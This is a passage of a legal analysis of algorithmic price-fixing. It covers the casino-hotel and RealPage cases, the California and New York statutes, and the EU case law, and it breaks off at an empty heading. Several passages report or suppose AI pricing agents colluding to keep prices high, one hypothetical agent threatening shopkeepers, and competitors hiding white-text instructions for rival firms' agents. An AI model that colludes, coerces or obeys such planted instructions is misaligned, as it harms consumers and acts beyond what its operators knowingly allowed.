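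The Third Circuit answers that the guests could not be expected to explain how Cendyn's private software works before seeing any documents. Otherwise, a vendor could protect its customers from claims by keeping its design secret. But whether the software pools data is a simpler question than how it does so, and claimants who suspect pooling can at least allege it plainly. The generous reading also means that if the software turns out not to use competitors' data, the hotels will have spent a great deal on discovery to establish that.

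The judges tried to limit their ruling. They wrote that there is nothing inherently wrong with using algorithms to compete, and that they were making no assumptions about how Cendyn's software works. The International Center for Law & Economics, which supported the hotels, had asked whether petrol stations that use the same formula in a spreadsheet would also be breaking the law. The court distinguished such tools from Rainmaker because, according to the guests, Rainmaker collected private data from most of the market and returned it as recommended prices. The court borrowed a test from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting chair of the FTC, under which an algorithm probably may not collect every firm's confidential pricing plans and then tell them all what to charge if a person may not do so.

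### How far the two rulings conflict

Lawyers disagree about whether the decisions create a circuit split, in which federal appeals courts in different regions answer the same legal question differently. The Supreme Court is more likely to take a case that would resolve such a split. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) writes that the decisions create a split in nearly identical cases. Crowell & Moring's *Room Rate Roulette* (2026) calls the split "arguable". Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) considers the rulings "largely reconcilable".

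| | Las Vegas | Atlantic City |
|---|---|---|
| Claim that the appeals court decided | Each hotel's separate licence restrained competition | The hotels agreed with one another through Cendyn |
| Competitors' private data | The guests did not allege that Cendyn used it | The guests alleged that Cendyn used it, as the Third Circuit read the complaint |
| Recommended prices accepted | 90%, according to Cendyn's marketing | 90% |
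| Overrides | Staff needed permission | Staff needed permission, and Cendyn scored each hotel |
| Period of adoption | 2004 to about 2014 | 2004 to 2018 |
| Result | Dismissed | Reinstated |

Arnold & Porter are closer to right about the law. The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether the Las Vegas hotels had formed a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, and the Third Circuit did not hold that separate licences are illegal. Judge Bea wrote that hotels which agreed among themselves to follow a vendor's prices would "undoubtedly" violate section 1. The two courts would directly conflict only if the Ninth Circuit rejected a hub-and-spoke claim in which the guests alleged pooled data.

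But the facts of the two cases differ less than Arnold & Porter suggest. The firm lists the Atlantic City hotels' acceptance of 90 per cent of recommended prices as one of three differences, although the Las Vegas guests cited the same figure from Cendyn's marketing. In August 2025 the Atlantic City casinos themselves told the Third Circuit that the Las Vegas claims were "nearly identical", as Briseño (2025) reports in *NJ Casinos Say 9th Circ. Ruling Backs Axing Price-Fixing Suit*.

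The courts draw different inferences when a hotel charges more and fills fewer rooms. Bea assumed that the hotels had made no agreement and saw this as ordinary profit-seeking. The Third Circuit saw it as a sign of collusion, partly because the guests had alleged that the hotels shared data. Another court could agree with both on the law and still struggle to decide whether a particular complaint describes tacit collusion or a conspiracy.

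The Third Circuit's disagreement is with the trial judge in Nevada, who dismissed the Las Vegas hub-and-spoke claim. The New Jersey judge followed her reasoning, but the Third Circuit rejected it for the Atlantic City complaint. The Ninth Circuit has never reviewed her reasoning.

### What the Atlantic City guests still have to prove

The case has gone back to the trial court in New Jersey. To reach a jury, the guests will generally need evidence that tends to exclude the possibility that the hotels acted independently, a standard the Supreme Court set in the 1980s.

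Cendyn's documents should show whether the software used one hotel's private data to calculate another's price. If it did, an expert could rerun the algorithm without the competitors' data and see how far the recommended prices fell. If it did not, the guests would lose the fact that most clearly separates their case from the one in Las Vegas. Each hotel's records should also show how often it accepted the recommended price. The Third Circuit applied a 90 per cent acceptance rate to these hotels, but that was Cendyn's description of its clients, and some hotels may have overridden the software much more often than others.

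As of early December 2026, the casinos do not appear to have obtained a rehearing or asked the Supreme Court to review the decision. The deadline for asking the Supreme Court was normally 27 October, but the Court can extend it by up to 60 days. A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit Reverses Dismissal Of Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Atlantic City Casino-Hotels* (2026), a summary dated 1 September, mentions no step beyond the return to the trial court.

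No other appeals court seems to have ruled on such a claim since. Trial courts have mostly allowed claims where claimants alleged that software users pooled sensitive data, as in the cases about rent-setting software, and dismissed claims where they did not, according to Kully and Kadoura. Arnold & Porter note that a federal court in Illinois dismissed *Segal v. Amadeus*, a claim against a travel technology company, in March 2026, four months before the Third Circuit's decision.

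### Buying a tool and keeping the final say

The Atlantic City hotels argued that they chose the software for different reasons, that there were gaps between their decisions to adopt it, and that they still controlled their own prices, according to Law360's *Power Over Pricing Doomed AI Antitrust Suit, Casinos Tell 3rd Circuit* (2025). Many deployers would defend themselves in a similar way.

In the Las Vegas case, the argument that each hotel had bought the software separately was enough for the hotels to win. Judge Bea held that a hotel may knowingly choose the same software as its competitors, as long as they have not agreed to do so. The same argument failed in Atlantic City because the guests were challenging how the hotels used the software together, not how they came to buy it, and a hotel that buys software independently can still join a conspiracy later.

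The Las Vegas hotels' freedom to reject the software's prices helped them only because the claim was about their licences, and a licence that leaves a hotel free to set its prices does not restrain it. Judge Bea added in a footnote that non-binding recommendations would not protect hotels that had agreed to follow them. The Third Circuit agreed. It quoted an old Supreme Court ruling that prices are fixed "when they are agreed upon", whether or not the conspirators always charge them, but accepted that a claim might well fail if the defendants routinely charged other prices.

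A high acceptance rate is ambiguous evidence of agreement. Bea pointed out that a hotel may accept most recommendations because it trusts them or wants to save effort. The shopkeeper who clicks "accept" on all four hundred prices each morning may never have thought about a competitor. A high rate supports an inference of agreement only if there is also some reason to think that each firm was counting on the others to accept.

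Suppose the office shop and the corner shop rent pricing agents from the same vendor, and both end up charging $3.00 for a can. If the vendor uses only each shop's own sales and public prices, both rulings favour the shops. If the vendor advertises that it sets prices using every customer's private sales data and prevents price wars, and both owners sign up and follow its prices, their conduct is much closer to what was alleged in Atlantic City. The owners could still say that no one explicitly agreed with a rival, but a court could infer an agreement from what each owner knew and did.

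If the vendor pools the data secretly, the owners have a better defence, because they cannot commit to a scheme they do not know about. The defence weakens if an owner finds out and keeps using the software. The law is less certain when an owner lets the agent set every price without keeping the final say. Bea expressly left open whether a firm restrains trade when it independently hands binding pricing decisions to someone else.

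If the two shops instead use separate agents that share no data, and the agents learn to keep the price at $3.00, there is no hub. Neither owner has given anything to a common vendor expecting the other to do the same, so a court would need other evidence that the owners had agreed.

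## RealPage and the laws on shared pricing software

The Atlantic City guests still have to find out whether Cendyn's software used one hotel's private data to advise another. The US Justice Department alleges that RealPage, a Texas software company, used one landlord's private data to advise another on apartment rents, and the department's case papers describe the software in much more detail. In 2022 ProPublica reported that RealPage was helping landlords set rents in a way that legal experts said could lead to cartel-like behaviour. Renters began to sue later that year, and the department sued in August 2024.

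### From private leases to a recommended rent

Landlords use property management software, some of it RealPage's own, to collect rent and track leases. Two RealPage pricing products, YieldStar and AI Revenue Management, drew on data from this software, according to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains its settlement with the company. The data included rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts. A third product, Lease Rent Options, used figures that landlords entered themselves, sometimes including competitors' private data.

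AI Revenue Management used the pooled records in two ways. RealPage trained models on them to predict how likely a prospective tenant was to apply for a flat and a current tenant was to renew. When the software ran for a particular building, it combined these predictions with other data, including competing buildings' private data, and recommended a rent for each group of similar flats.

Some of RealPage's rules pushed its recommended rents up. Suppose competing one-bedroom flats rent for between $1,800 and $2,200 a month, and a building with many vacancies would do best by charging $1,700. According to the complaint, the software did not recommend a rent below the bottom of the competitors' range, so it would suggest $1,800. But it could recommend more than $2,200 if demand were strong. The department calls the lower limit a "hard floor" and the upper limit a "soft ceiling". Another rule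 raised the recommended rent once a group of flats reached its target occupancy.

Landlords could turn on a feature that automatically accepted recommendations within certain limits. RealPage also employed pricing advisers, who helped landlords with rents and software settings. The settlement bars the company from impeding landlords who want to reject a price, rewarding them for accepting one, or giving its own staff incentives to get prices accepted. The department evidently thought landlords were less free to refuse prices than they appeared.

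With automatic acceptance on, nobody at the landlord's office would have chosen the $1,800 rent or decided against a cut, but someone at RealPage had decided that the software should not go below the floor. The GPT-4 agents in the experiments, by contrast, kept prices high although their instructions mentioned only profit.

### The Justice Department's claims

The department and several states first sued RealPage alone, then added six large landlords as defendants in January 2025. They claimed under section 1 of the Sherman Act that RealPage and the landlords had agreed to share and use sensitive information. They also claimed that by agreeing to use the software as RealPage had designed it, each landlord had agreed to align its pricing with its competitors'. The department separately accused RealPage of monopolising the market for rent-setting software, arguing that other vendors could not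 compete without collecting private data in the same way.

The claim about alignment resembles the one that failed in Las Vegas, since it relies on each landlord's own agreement with the vendor. But the department alleges that RealPage pooled private data, and Judge Bea said such pooling might have changed his analysis.

The Justice Department also alleges that RealPage and landlords knew what the software did. They allegedly said that "a rising tide" raises all ships to explain how it would move rents. In September 2026, in papers about the landlord Pinnacle, the department wrote that adopting the software was likely to align prices and that landlords "understand this likely effect". A landlord could not answer this by saying it never wanted its rents to follow anyone else's, because the allegation is about what the landlord understood.

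### The consent judgment

On 24 November 2025, RealPage and the Justice Department proposed a consent judgment, a court order that both sides accept. A federal judge in North Carolina approved it in May 2026, according to *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026). The table gives the main terms of the department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025).

| Subject | What RealPage must do |
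|---|---|
| Recommending a rent | Stop using competing landlords' private data, with narrow exceptions |
| Training models | Use other landlords' private data only if it is at least 12 months old and not from a lease still in force |
| Geography | Let its three existing models learn differences between states but nothing more local, and let new models learn only national patterns |
| Price floors and ceilings | Let recommendations fall below the floor as far as they can rise above the ceiling |
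| Automatic acceptance | Offer it only if each landlord sets its own limits |
| Rejected prices | Not prohibit, discourage or impede rejections, or reward acceptance |
| Meetings of landlords | Not discuss pricing strategies, or market trends based on private data |
| Supervision | Accept a monitor for three years, or up to four and a half if the department extends the term, who can inspect its code |

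The judgment lasts seven years, although the department can end it after four. Only about 7 per cent of American leases run for more than a year, so data at least 16 months old contains almost no current leases, and RealPage may treat it as containing none.

The geographic limit applies to what the models learn, although officials have summarised it as a ban on reporting rents for areas smaller than a state. A model may learn that tenants in Texas renew more often than tenants in Ohio, but not that flats in central Dallas have become scarce. Apart from some older survey results, RealPage's software may not show a landlord competitors' private data, even as an average.

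There is also an exception for new buildings. If a building has less than two years of records and its owner has no comparable property, RealPage may borrow data from another owner's building in a different metropolitan area. It cannot give the same borrowed data to two competing owners in one area, because their rents might then move together.

Under these terms, the harm comes from the exchange of private data and from design features that favoured higher rents. The department writes that firms should not base prices on insight from their competitors' private data. It did not object to software that recommends rents, or to one vendor advising many competing landlords. The monitor can check most of the terms by reading RealPage's code and data, without establishing what anyone intended.

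Critics think the department asked for too little. In Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters'*, one of them calls the settlement "a green light to algorithmic price-fixing across the economy". RealPage can still advise most of the landlords in a city, using their public asking rents and models trained on their older private data. If rents stayed high because every landlord followed similar advice, and not because the private data were recent, the judgment might change little. The agents in the pricing experiments kept prices high without their competitors' private data.

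However, the "green light" is narrower than the criticism suggests. The department says it chose the terms for the rental industry, where most leases last a year. A vendor to supermarkets or hotels cannot assume that the department would accept 12-month-old data.

Real Estate News (2025) reports that RealPage paid the Justice Department no penalty and admitted no wrongdoing. Renters also cannot use the judgment as initial proof of their own claims.

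### The landlords and the renters

By September 2026, five of the six landlords in the department's case had settled with it. Multifamily Dive identified the sixth as Camden Property Trust. States have continued with their own claims. Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States* reports that LivCor agreed in June to pay $7 million in penalties. In September, a group of states asked the court to reject RealPage's argument that the federal settlement had made their claims moot.

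Renters have recovered much more. A federal court in Tennessee has approved settlements of nearly $360 million in their case against RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators, according to Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. The money is for people who rented between October 2018 and November 2025 in buildings licensed to use the software. The largest payments in a group of 11 settlements are $56 million from Equity Residential and $53 million each from Camden and Mid-America, according to Bloomberg Law's *Camden Property Trust, Others Ink $218 Million Price-Fixing Deal* (2026).

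The same Tennessee court ruled in July 2026 that five attorneys general could still seek fines and court orders against RealPage and landlords, but not damages for residents already covered by the renters' settlements (Law360, *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*).

The defendants who settled with the renters deny wrongdoing, and the court did not decide who was right. The settlement amounts are weak evidence that landlords conspired, because defendants who lose an antitrust trial must pay three times the plaintiffs' losses and so have a strong reason to settle even doubtful claims. The amounts are better evidence of how much a deployer may have to pay if its defense is that it only followed a vendor's recommendations.

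In *Duffy v. Yardi Systems*, a case about another vendor of rent software, a federal judge in Seattle ruled in December 2024 that renters' allegations of algorithmic price fixing could support a claim under the per se rule. A year earlier, the Tennessee court had chosen the rule of reason, which lets landlords point to the software's benefits, for the renters' claims against RealPage. The Seattle ruling, like those in the casino hotel cases, came before anyone had proved the allegations.

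### The Justice Department's answer to "The model did it"

Price fixing is a crime in the United States, and individuals can go to prison for up to ten years. Daniel Glad of the Justice Department gave the fullest official reply so far to the defence that no one decided the outcome in *Old Crime, New Code*, a speech in San Francisco on 14 May 2026. He said that the RealPage case was civil because of its evidence, and that prosecutors would bring criminal charges if they could prove an agreement among competitors beyond reasonable doubt.

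Glad asked three questions about prices that come from a language model or other AI. The first was what the agreement would be. Suppose two competitors give the same model private data about their prices and capacity, and both follow its recommendations. Glad said the analysis would begin, and on some facts end, with whether each firm understood that its data would shape the advice the other received and relied on.

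He extended this to general-purpose language models. He said that most AI providers train on their users' inputs by default, so if competitors know this and enter confidential figures, the model could become the hub of a conspiracy. This example is less convincing because business contracts for language models commonly rule out training on the customer's data, and one shop's figures would be a tiny part of what a large model learns from. A vendor that built a pricing service around a group of competitors' data would be a more realistic hub.

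Glad then asked where intent lies if a model rather than a person designs the pricing rule. In his view, intent "travels with the human decision to contribute to and rely on" the system. It depends on "what you knew and what you did with what you knew", not on who wrote the code. A manager who knowingly uses software to do what would be illegal in person therefore has the necessary intent, even without ever seeing a price.

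The Sherman Act does not require a defendant to have known that the conduct was a crime. A manager who knew that competitors' private data shaped the prices, and relied on competitors to follow those prices too, could not avoid liability by showing that a lawyer had approved the software.

Glad said that whether the per se rule applies depends on what competitors do, not on how new their software is. The rule covers competitors who have agreed to stop competing, whether through the design of a system, an exchange of information or an understanding that they will all follow an algorithm. He contrasted *Yardi* with the two casino hotel cases, which trial judges had dismissed. The Third Circuit revived the Atlantic City claim two months after he spoke, so the contrast is now weaker.

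Glad said that "The model did it" is not compliance, and he also rejected "We just follow the model" as an answer. He advised companies to find out what data goes into their pricing tools and where the results go. He also warned that software leaves more evidence than a conversation. Queries to a language model leave logs, and the engineers, data scientists and sales staff who worked on a tool can report it. In January 2026 the department paid an antitrust whistleblower $1 million, its first such reward.

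Glad's answer rules out the claim that no person set the price. It also weakens the claim that no person agreed with a rival, because an understanding about shared data may be enough. But all his examples still require a person who knew what was happening. The two competitors understand what the model does with their data, and the users of the language model know how its provider trains it. Even the autonomous agent that coordinates with other firms' agents belongs to someone who is already a conspirator.

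The speech therefore does not cover the office shop and the corner shop whose separate agents learn to charge $3.00 for a can, and it is unclear whether it covers a vendor that secretly pools data. An owner who suspected secret pooling and deliberately avoided asking would be at risk, because American courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. A merely careless owner would not have committed this crime.

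In a footnote, Glad cites a 2023 article by Aslihan Asil and Thomas Wollmann, who think a firm would probably be criminally liable if its AI tool communicated with a competitor's pricing manager. This scenario is closer to the emails in the vending-machine simulation, although the competitor's manager would still know about the exchange. Glad said he was not announcing a theory for future charges, and a court need not accept his account of intent.

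### California and coercion

California and New York have laws specifically for shared pricing software. California's *AB 325* (2025) applies to every industry. In force since January 2026, it amends the Cartwright Act, the state's main antitrust law. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as "any methodology", including software, that is "used by two or more persons" and "uses competitor data to recommend, align, stabilize, set, or otherwise influence" a price or another commercial term, such as how much to sell.

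Using or distributing such an algorithm is illegal in two situations: when it is part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, which was already illegal without an algorithm, and when the person using or distributing it "coerces another person to set or adopt" a price that it recommends. The coercion rule does not mention intent or require the coerced business to have agreed to anything with a competitor, so a vendor could break it by forcing a single customer to follow the recommended prices.

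The act does not define coercion, and the law firm Morgan Lewis warns in its commentary *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025) that this creates uncertainty. If a vendor doubled its fee for any shop that rejected more than a tenth of its recommended prices, that would look like coercion. It is harder to classify a screen that lets users accept a price with one click but requires a written reason to reject it, or a score like the one Cendyn allegedly gave hotels for their overrides.

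If a vendor's pricing agent learned by itself to send threatening messages to shopkeepers who rejected its prices, the vendor might argue that no person coerced anyone, since coercion usually takes a deliberate act. California's *Civil Code* would make that argument difficult because it bars defendants from arguing that their AI caused harm autonomously.

AB 325 also makes it easier to start any claim under the Cartwright Act, whether or not the claim involves software. A complaint must include facts that make a conspiracy plausible, but it need not include "facts tending to exclude the possibility of independent action". The law firm Pillsbury describes this as a lower standard than the one Supreme Court precedent sets for federal cases. The difference may matter mostly in California state courts, because federal courts generally apply federal rules to complaints.

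The lower pleading standard does not change what a claimant must prove at trial, where a shop can still win if it never agreed with anyone. But more claimants will get to see the vendor's documents and logs, which may show who knew what the software did. Davis Polk lawyers summarize the change in the Daily Journal's *AB 325 and SB 763* as "same prohibited conduct, new lower pleading standard". That summary is slightly inaccurate, because the coercion rule also changes what conduct is prohibited.

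An earlier version of the bill would have covered more software. A California Assembly committee analysis defines a common pricing algorithm as a process that "processes the same or substantially similar data" to recommend or set prices, with no mention of competitors. A formula that two shops used to add a margin to the same wholesale prices might have qualified. The final text covers such a formula only if it also uses competitor data.

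### New York and reckless disregard

New York's law applies only to rented homes, but it goes further. It took effect in December 2025 and adds section 340-b to the state's antitrust law. According to the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S7882* (2025), an "algorithmic device" is a machine or program that "on its own or with human assistance performs a coordinating function". To perform that function, software has to:

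- collect past or current rents, supply levels, or lease end and renewal dates from two or more owners or managers
- process that information
- recommend rents, renewal terms, occupancy levels or other lease terms.

A vendor breaks this law if it "knowingly or with reckless disregard" facilitates an agreement not to compete, including by licensing shared pricing software. The law exempts software that landlords use to set rent or income limits under rent regulation or affordable housing programmes.

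The rule for landlords, reproduced in FindLaw's *Agreements to not compete with respect to residential rental dwelling units*, is more unusual. If a landlord knowingly or with reckless disregard sets rents based on a device's recommendations, this counts as "an unlawful agreement". The state does not have to show that the landlord reached an understanding with any other landlord or expected others to follow the same advice.

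In effect, New York has replaced the need to prove an agreement with a requirement of knowledge or recklessness. The most natural reading is that the landlord must have known of the coordinating function or recklessly disregarded it. Suppose a landlord's vendor advertises that its prices reflect "what your market is really paying", and the landlord never asks where the figures come from. That landlord may lack the knowledge needed for a crime under Glad's account of federal law, but a court applying New York's law could find that it recklessly disregarded an obvious risk.

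The recklessness standard still protects some landlords. If the vendor falsely told its customers in writing that it used only each customer's own records, a landlord who had no reason to doubt this would have a good defence. In New York, a landlord can therefore still argue that no person could have known what the software was doing, but it is no defence that no person agreed with a rival.

### Public data and agents that nobody shares

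Neither definition contains an exception for public data. The table applies both laws to five situations.

| Situation | California, all industries | New York, rented homes |
|---|---|---|
| A vendor pools competitors' private data, and its customers know | Illegal if the customers conspired | Illegal to set rents on its recommendations |
| A vendor pools the data secretly | Customers who do not know cannot conspire | Illegal only for a landlord that recklessly disregarded the risk |
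| Competitors share software that uses only public prices | Covered by the definition, but legal without conspiracy or coercion | Unclear |
| One firm's own program reads competitors' public prices | Outside the definition | Unclear |
| Two firms' separate agents learn to keep prices high | Legal without conspiracy or coercion | Unclear |

It is unclear whether New York's law covers public data, because the law refers to collecting information "from" owners. Software that copies rents from public listings collects information about other owners, but it is debatable whether it collects the information from them. RealPage reads the law as covering public data. CRE Daily's *Rent Pricing Lawsuit Faces New York Challenge*, a trade report, reads it the same way and says that the law bars landlords from pooling rental data "regardless of data type". However, the word "pooling" supports the opposite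 reading, because a landlord does not pool its data by posting an advertisement.

If New York's law does cover public data, it applies even to software that only one landlord uses, because the definition of an algorithmic device depends on how many owners' data the software collects, not on how many owners use it. A landlord's own agent that read two competitors' websites every morning could therefore qualify. The law would then cover learned collusion over rents even without any agreement between the landlords, but it would also cover an agent that read the listings and undercut everyone.

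The definition covers software that recommends rents, so it might not cover a fully automatic agent that sets them directly. A court would probably resist a reading that exempted landlords for removing the last human check, and the law does refer to devices that work "on their own".

California's definition does not cover an agent that only one firm uses. It is less clear whether it covers the office shop's and corner shop's agents if they come from different vendors but run on the same language model. The model might count as a "methodology" that two firms use, and it would be using competitor data if each agent gave it the other shop's price. This would matter little without proof of a conspiracy or coercion, and two agents that only match each other's $3.00 price are not evidence of either.

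### Free speech and useful software

RealPage sued New York's attorney general, Letitia James, in November 2025 to block the state's rental pricing law. The company argues that the law violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech by banning advice (Perlman, 2026, *RealPage Defends Case Challenging NY Rental Pricing Law*). RealPage said in a statement that the law would prohibit "the use of math and publicly available information" to advise landlords (quoted in techyes, *RealPage is suing to block New York's law*).

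James asked the court in January 2026 to dismiss the case. She argued that RealPage was trying to undermine antitrust enforcement and loosen long-standing limits on commercial speech (May, 2026, *RealPage rent-setting ban challenge could erode antitrust laws, New York AG says*). RealPage opposed her request in February.

Each side has a strong argument about part of what the law may cover. The First Amendment does not protect people who use words to fix prices, and a vendor that passes competitors' private rents between them is much like a person who carries messages for a cartel. A vendor that reads public listings and tells one landlord that a flat is worth $2,000 is closer to an estate agent or a newspaper. Reading "from" narrowly would make the law easier to defend, but it would leave out agents that learn to keep rents high from public listings.

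The same federal district court had already dismissed a First Amendment challenge to New York's requirement that firms disclose personalised pricing in October 2025, according to Clark Hill's *NY Algorithmic Pricing Act Withstands First Amendment Challenge*. That ruling helps James only a little, because courts are generally more willing to let a state make firms disclose a fact than forbid them to give advice.

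Critics also object that these laws restrict useful software. Suppose the owner of a 12-flat building in Albany advertises a flat at $2,100. A program that reads public listings shows that similar flats are now listed at $1,950, and the owner lowers the rent to match. If New York's law covers public data, that rent cut may count as an unlawful agreement, although the owner could legally have read the same advertisements and reached the same price without software. A large landlord would need the program less because it has plenty of its own records. The Justice Department recognised a similar problem when it let RealPage borrow data for smaller and less established owners.

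The objection is weaker in California. Pillsbury calls AB 325's definition "sweeping", and it would cover a supermarket's price-matching tool if another firm used the same tool. But using the tool is illegal only if the supermarket also conspires or coerces someone. Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* suggests that the law may therefore not prohibit anything that was legal before. The cost to honest firms is more likely to come from complaints that survive long enough to require expensive searches of their records.

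## Eturas and European competition law

New York passed a special law to cover landlords who never made any agreement with one another. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem under the ordinary competition rules in a 2016 case about discounts on package holidays. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between firms that restrict competition, as well as "concerted practices", in which firms coordinate without reaching an agreement.

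### A cap on holiday discounts

Eturas, a Lithuanian company, licensed its online booking system, E-TURAS, to travel agencies, which used it to sell holidays on their own websites. The licence did not allow Eturas to change the agencies' prices. On 25 August 2009 the company's director sent at least one agency an email headed "Vote", asking whether to reduce the online discount from 4 per cent to between 1 and 3 per cent.

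Two days later, at 12.20 pm, the system's administrator wrote to at least two agencies through its internal mailbox. From 2 pm, the software would automatically cut any discount above 3 per cent to that level. The administrator said this would protect the agencies' commission and "normalise the conditions of competition". An agency that had been taking 4 per cent off a €1,000 holiday would charge €970 instead of €960, unless its staff took extra technical steps to give a larger discount.

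One agency reported the cap to Lithuania's Competition Council, which decided in 2012 that Eturas and 30 agencies had broken the law. The agency that reported the cap was not fined. The others were fined a total of 5 million litas, about €1.45 million, according to EU Law Radar's *Case C-74/14, Eturas*.

The agencies argued that they were not liable for something Eturas had done by itself. Some said they had never received or read the message, because they made few of their sales through E-TURAS. Others had sold nothing through the system in the months concerned.

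### Knowing about the cap and saying nothing

The Court of Justice started from the rule that each firm must decide independently how to behave in the market. A firm may not use direct or indirect contact to influence its competitors' conduct or reveal its own plans to them, if the purpose or effect is to distort normal competition. For there to be a concerted practice, the firms must also act in the market afterwards because of the contact. Courts presume this causal link when a firm stays in the market, since it will probably take account of what it learned about its competitors' plans.

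Under the ruling, a court may presume that an agency took part if the agency knew about the message and did not object. The agencies did not have to meet or even reply. An agency that had read the message could expect the other users of E-TURAS to keep to 3 per cent, and by staying silent it tacitly accepted the plan.

The Competition Council wanted the courts to presume that the agencies knew about the message as well. It argued that a careful business cannot ignore messages about the tools it uses. The Court of Justice disagreed, because the agencies were entitled to the presumption of innocence. A court could not conclude just from the sending of the message that an agency ought to have known its contents. It could do so if other objective and consistent evidence supported that conclusion, but each agency had to have a realistic chance to rebut it, for example by proving that it had not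 opened that part of the system. If a court could not establish that an agency knew about the message, the cap in the software was not enough by itself to show that the agency had taken part.

An agency that knew of the message could still rebut the presumption by showing that it had publicly distanced itself from the plan, reported it to the authorities, or systematically given discounts above 3 per cent. A clear objection to the administrator could count as public distancing, because an agency had no way of knowing who else had received the message. Lithuania's Supreme Administrative Court then had to apply these rules to each agency, and gave its judgment later in 2016, according to the Kluwer Competition Law Blog (2017).

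A shop that rents a pricing agent receives similar messages in release notes and dashboard notices. Suppose the vendor announces that from Monday its agents will not recommend a price below $2.90 a can to any shop in the district. An owner who reads this and keeps using the agent is in the same position as the agencies that knew about the cap. Under the ruling, an owner who never opens the notice has a better defence, unless other evidence shows that they knew about the minimum. The vendor's records will often show which owners opened the notice.

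A language-model agent might read the notice when nobody at the shop does. *Agentic AI* (Prompers, Ford and colleagues, 2026), an article from the law firm Linklaters, describes the more troubling possibility that competitors hide instructions for one another's agents on their websites, for example in white text on a white background. If the office shop's agent found such an instruction on the corner shop's website and raised its price, a court would have to decide whether the office shop knew what its agent had read. A firm could hardly deny knowledge if an employee responsible for prices had read the same words, but the Court of Justice does not seem to have considered whether the same is true of an agent.

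### The adviser who wrote three bids

Six months after *Eturas*, the Court of Justice ruled in *VM Remonts*, a Latvian case about a firm's liability for the acts of an outside adviser. Three food companies bidding to supply kindergartens had all used the same adviser (Mondaq's *EU cartel and horizontal developments over the summer*). The adviser took one company's price as the starting point for the other two bids, which were 5 and 10 per cent lower (Eubelius' *An undertaking is not automatically liable for violations of competition law*).

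The first company, PK, had not authorised this and did not know about it. A regional court cancelled the Latvian competition authority's decision against PK, and Latvia's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether PK could nonetheless be liable.

The court began by distinguishing employees from service providers, according to Steptoe's *We're not together*. An employee works under the firm's direction, so the firm is in principle liable for what the employee does to restrict competition. It is not normally liable for an independent provider, but there are three exceptions:

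- the provider was in fact working under the firm's direction or control
- the firm knew about the anti-competitive aims of its competitors and the provider, and intended to contribute to them
- the firm could reasonably have foreseen their anti-competitive acts and was prepared to accept the risk.

As the law firm Noerr points out, the second exception does not apply to a firm that does not know the provider is using the firm's confidential data for other purposes. PK's liability therefore probably depended on the third exception, and the Court of Justice left that question to the Latvian courts.

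The legal scholar Sanchez-Graells finds the third exception the least satisfactory part of the ruling. One difficulty is that its two halves are hard to reconcile. What a firm could reasonably have foreseen depends on what a sensible firm would have noticed, but whether it was prepared to accept the risk seems to depend on what that firm actually thought, since a firm cannot knowingly accept a risk it has never considered.

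### Testing a rented pricing agent

Suppose the office shop and the corner shop rent agents from the same vendor, which uses each shop's private sales figures to set the other's prices. The corner shop's owner knows this and likes it, but the office shop's owner doesn't know and keeps charging $3.00 a can without asking how that price was set.

The first two exceptions probably don't apply to the office shop. The shop can switch the agent off but has no say in how the vendor handles data, so the vendor is not working under the shop's direction. The shop also cannot have intended to contribute to a plan it knew nothing about.

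Under the third exception, a competition authority would first have to identify the anti-competitive acts of the vendor and a competitor. Here, those acts are the exchange of private data and the corner shop's decision to rely on it. If the corner shop's owner were equally ignorant, it would be hard to say that any competitor had acted anti-competitively, and the exception might not apply to either shop.

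The authority would then have to show that the office shop could reasonably have foreseen those acts. A contract term that let the vendor use each shop's data "to improve prices for all customers" would be good evidence. So would a pattern in which the agent kept raising prices the day before the corner shop announced an increase. If the vendor had promised in writing to keep customers' data separate, and nothing suggested otherwise, the owner would have had little reason to suspect those acts.

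Finally, the authority would have to show that the owner was prepared to accept the risk. An owner who noticed the pattern and carried on because profits were up has accepted it, while one who asked the vendor, checked the answer and was ready to cancel the contract has not. The most difficult case, and probably the most common, is the owner who never thought about the risk. If courts treat indifference as acceptance, the third exception becomes close to a negligence rule. If they require a conscious choice, owners may have a defence when nobody thought about the risk, as well as when no person could have known about it.

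Once a court has found an infringement, carelessness is enough for a fine. EU law allows the European Commission to fine a firm up to 10 per cent of its turnover for breaking Article 101 "either intentionally or negligently".

### Vendors and other helpers

A vendor may object that it cannot restrict competition in a market where it sells nothing. AC-Treuhand, a Zurich consultancy, made this argument after the European Commission fined it for helping two cartels among producers of heat stabilisers, which are additives for plastics. The fines were €174,000 for each cartel. AC-Treuhand did not make or sell stabilisers, but from 1993 to 2000 it had organised the producers' meetings, supplied them with sales data and offered to mediate their disputes.

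In *AC-Treuhand v Commission* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union found nothing in the wording of the ban on anticompetitive agreements that limits it to firms active in the market concerned. With such a limit, the authorities could not stop a firm from actively helping a cartel in another industry. AC-Treuhand also argued that no consultancy could have foreseen this reading of the law in the 1990s, but since the ruling, a vendor of pricing software can no longer make that argument.

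The helper must have intended to contribute to the cartel's common aims. It must also have known what the members were doing, or have been able to foresee it and been prepared to take the risk. AC-Treuhand had acted "in full knowledge of the facts". A vendor would be in a similar position if it gathered private data from competing shops, told them that its prices would prevent price wars and sent advisers to discourage them from rejecting its recommendations. But a vendor that sells the same learning agent to two competitors and keeps their data separate has no cartel to help, even if the agents later learn to keep prices high.

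A current British investigation may show how far this principle extends. On 2 March 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) announced that it was investigating whether three competing hotel chains had shared sensitive information through a data provider. TLT's *CMA focus on AI and competition law* identifies the provider as CoStar, which runs a tool for comparing hotel prices and is also under investigation. The CMA has not yet had to prove anything, and a tool that shows hotels how they compare with the market may be less like a cartel than one that gives them prices to charge.

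Spain's competition authority has been investigating the taxi apps Uber, Cabify and Bolt, and the European Commission has said that several cases about algorithms are in preparation, according to Conventus Law.

### Official guidance on algorithms

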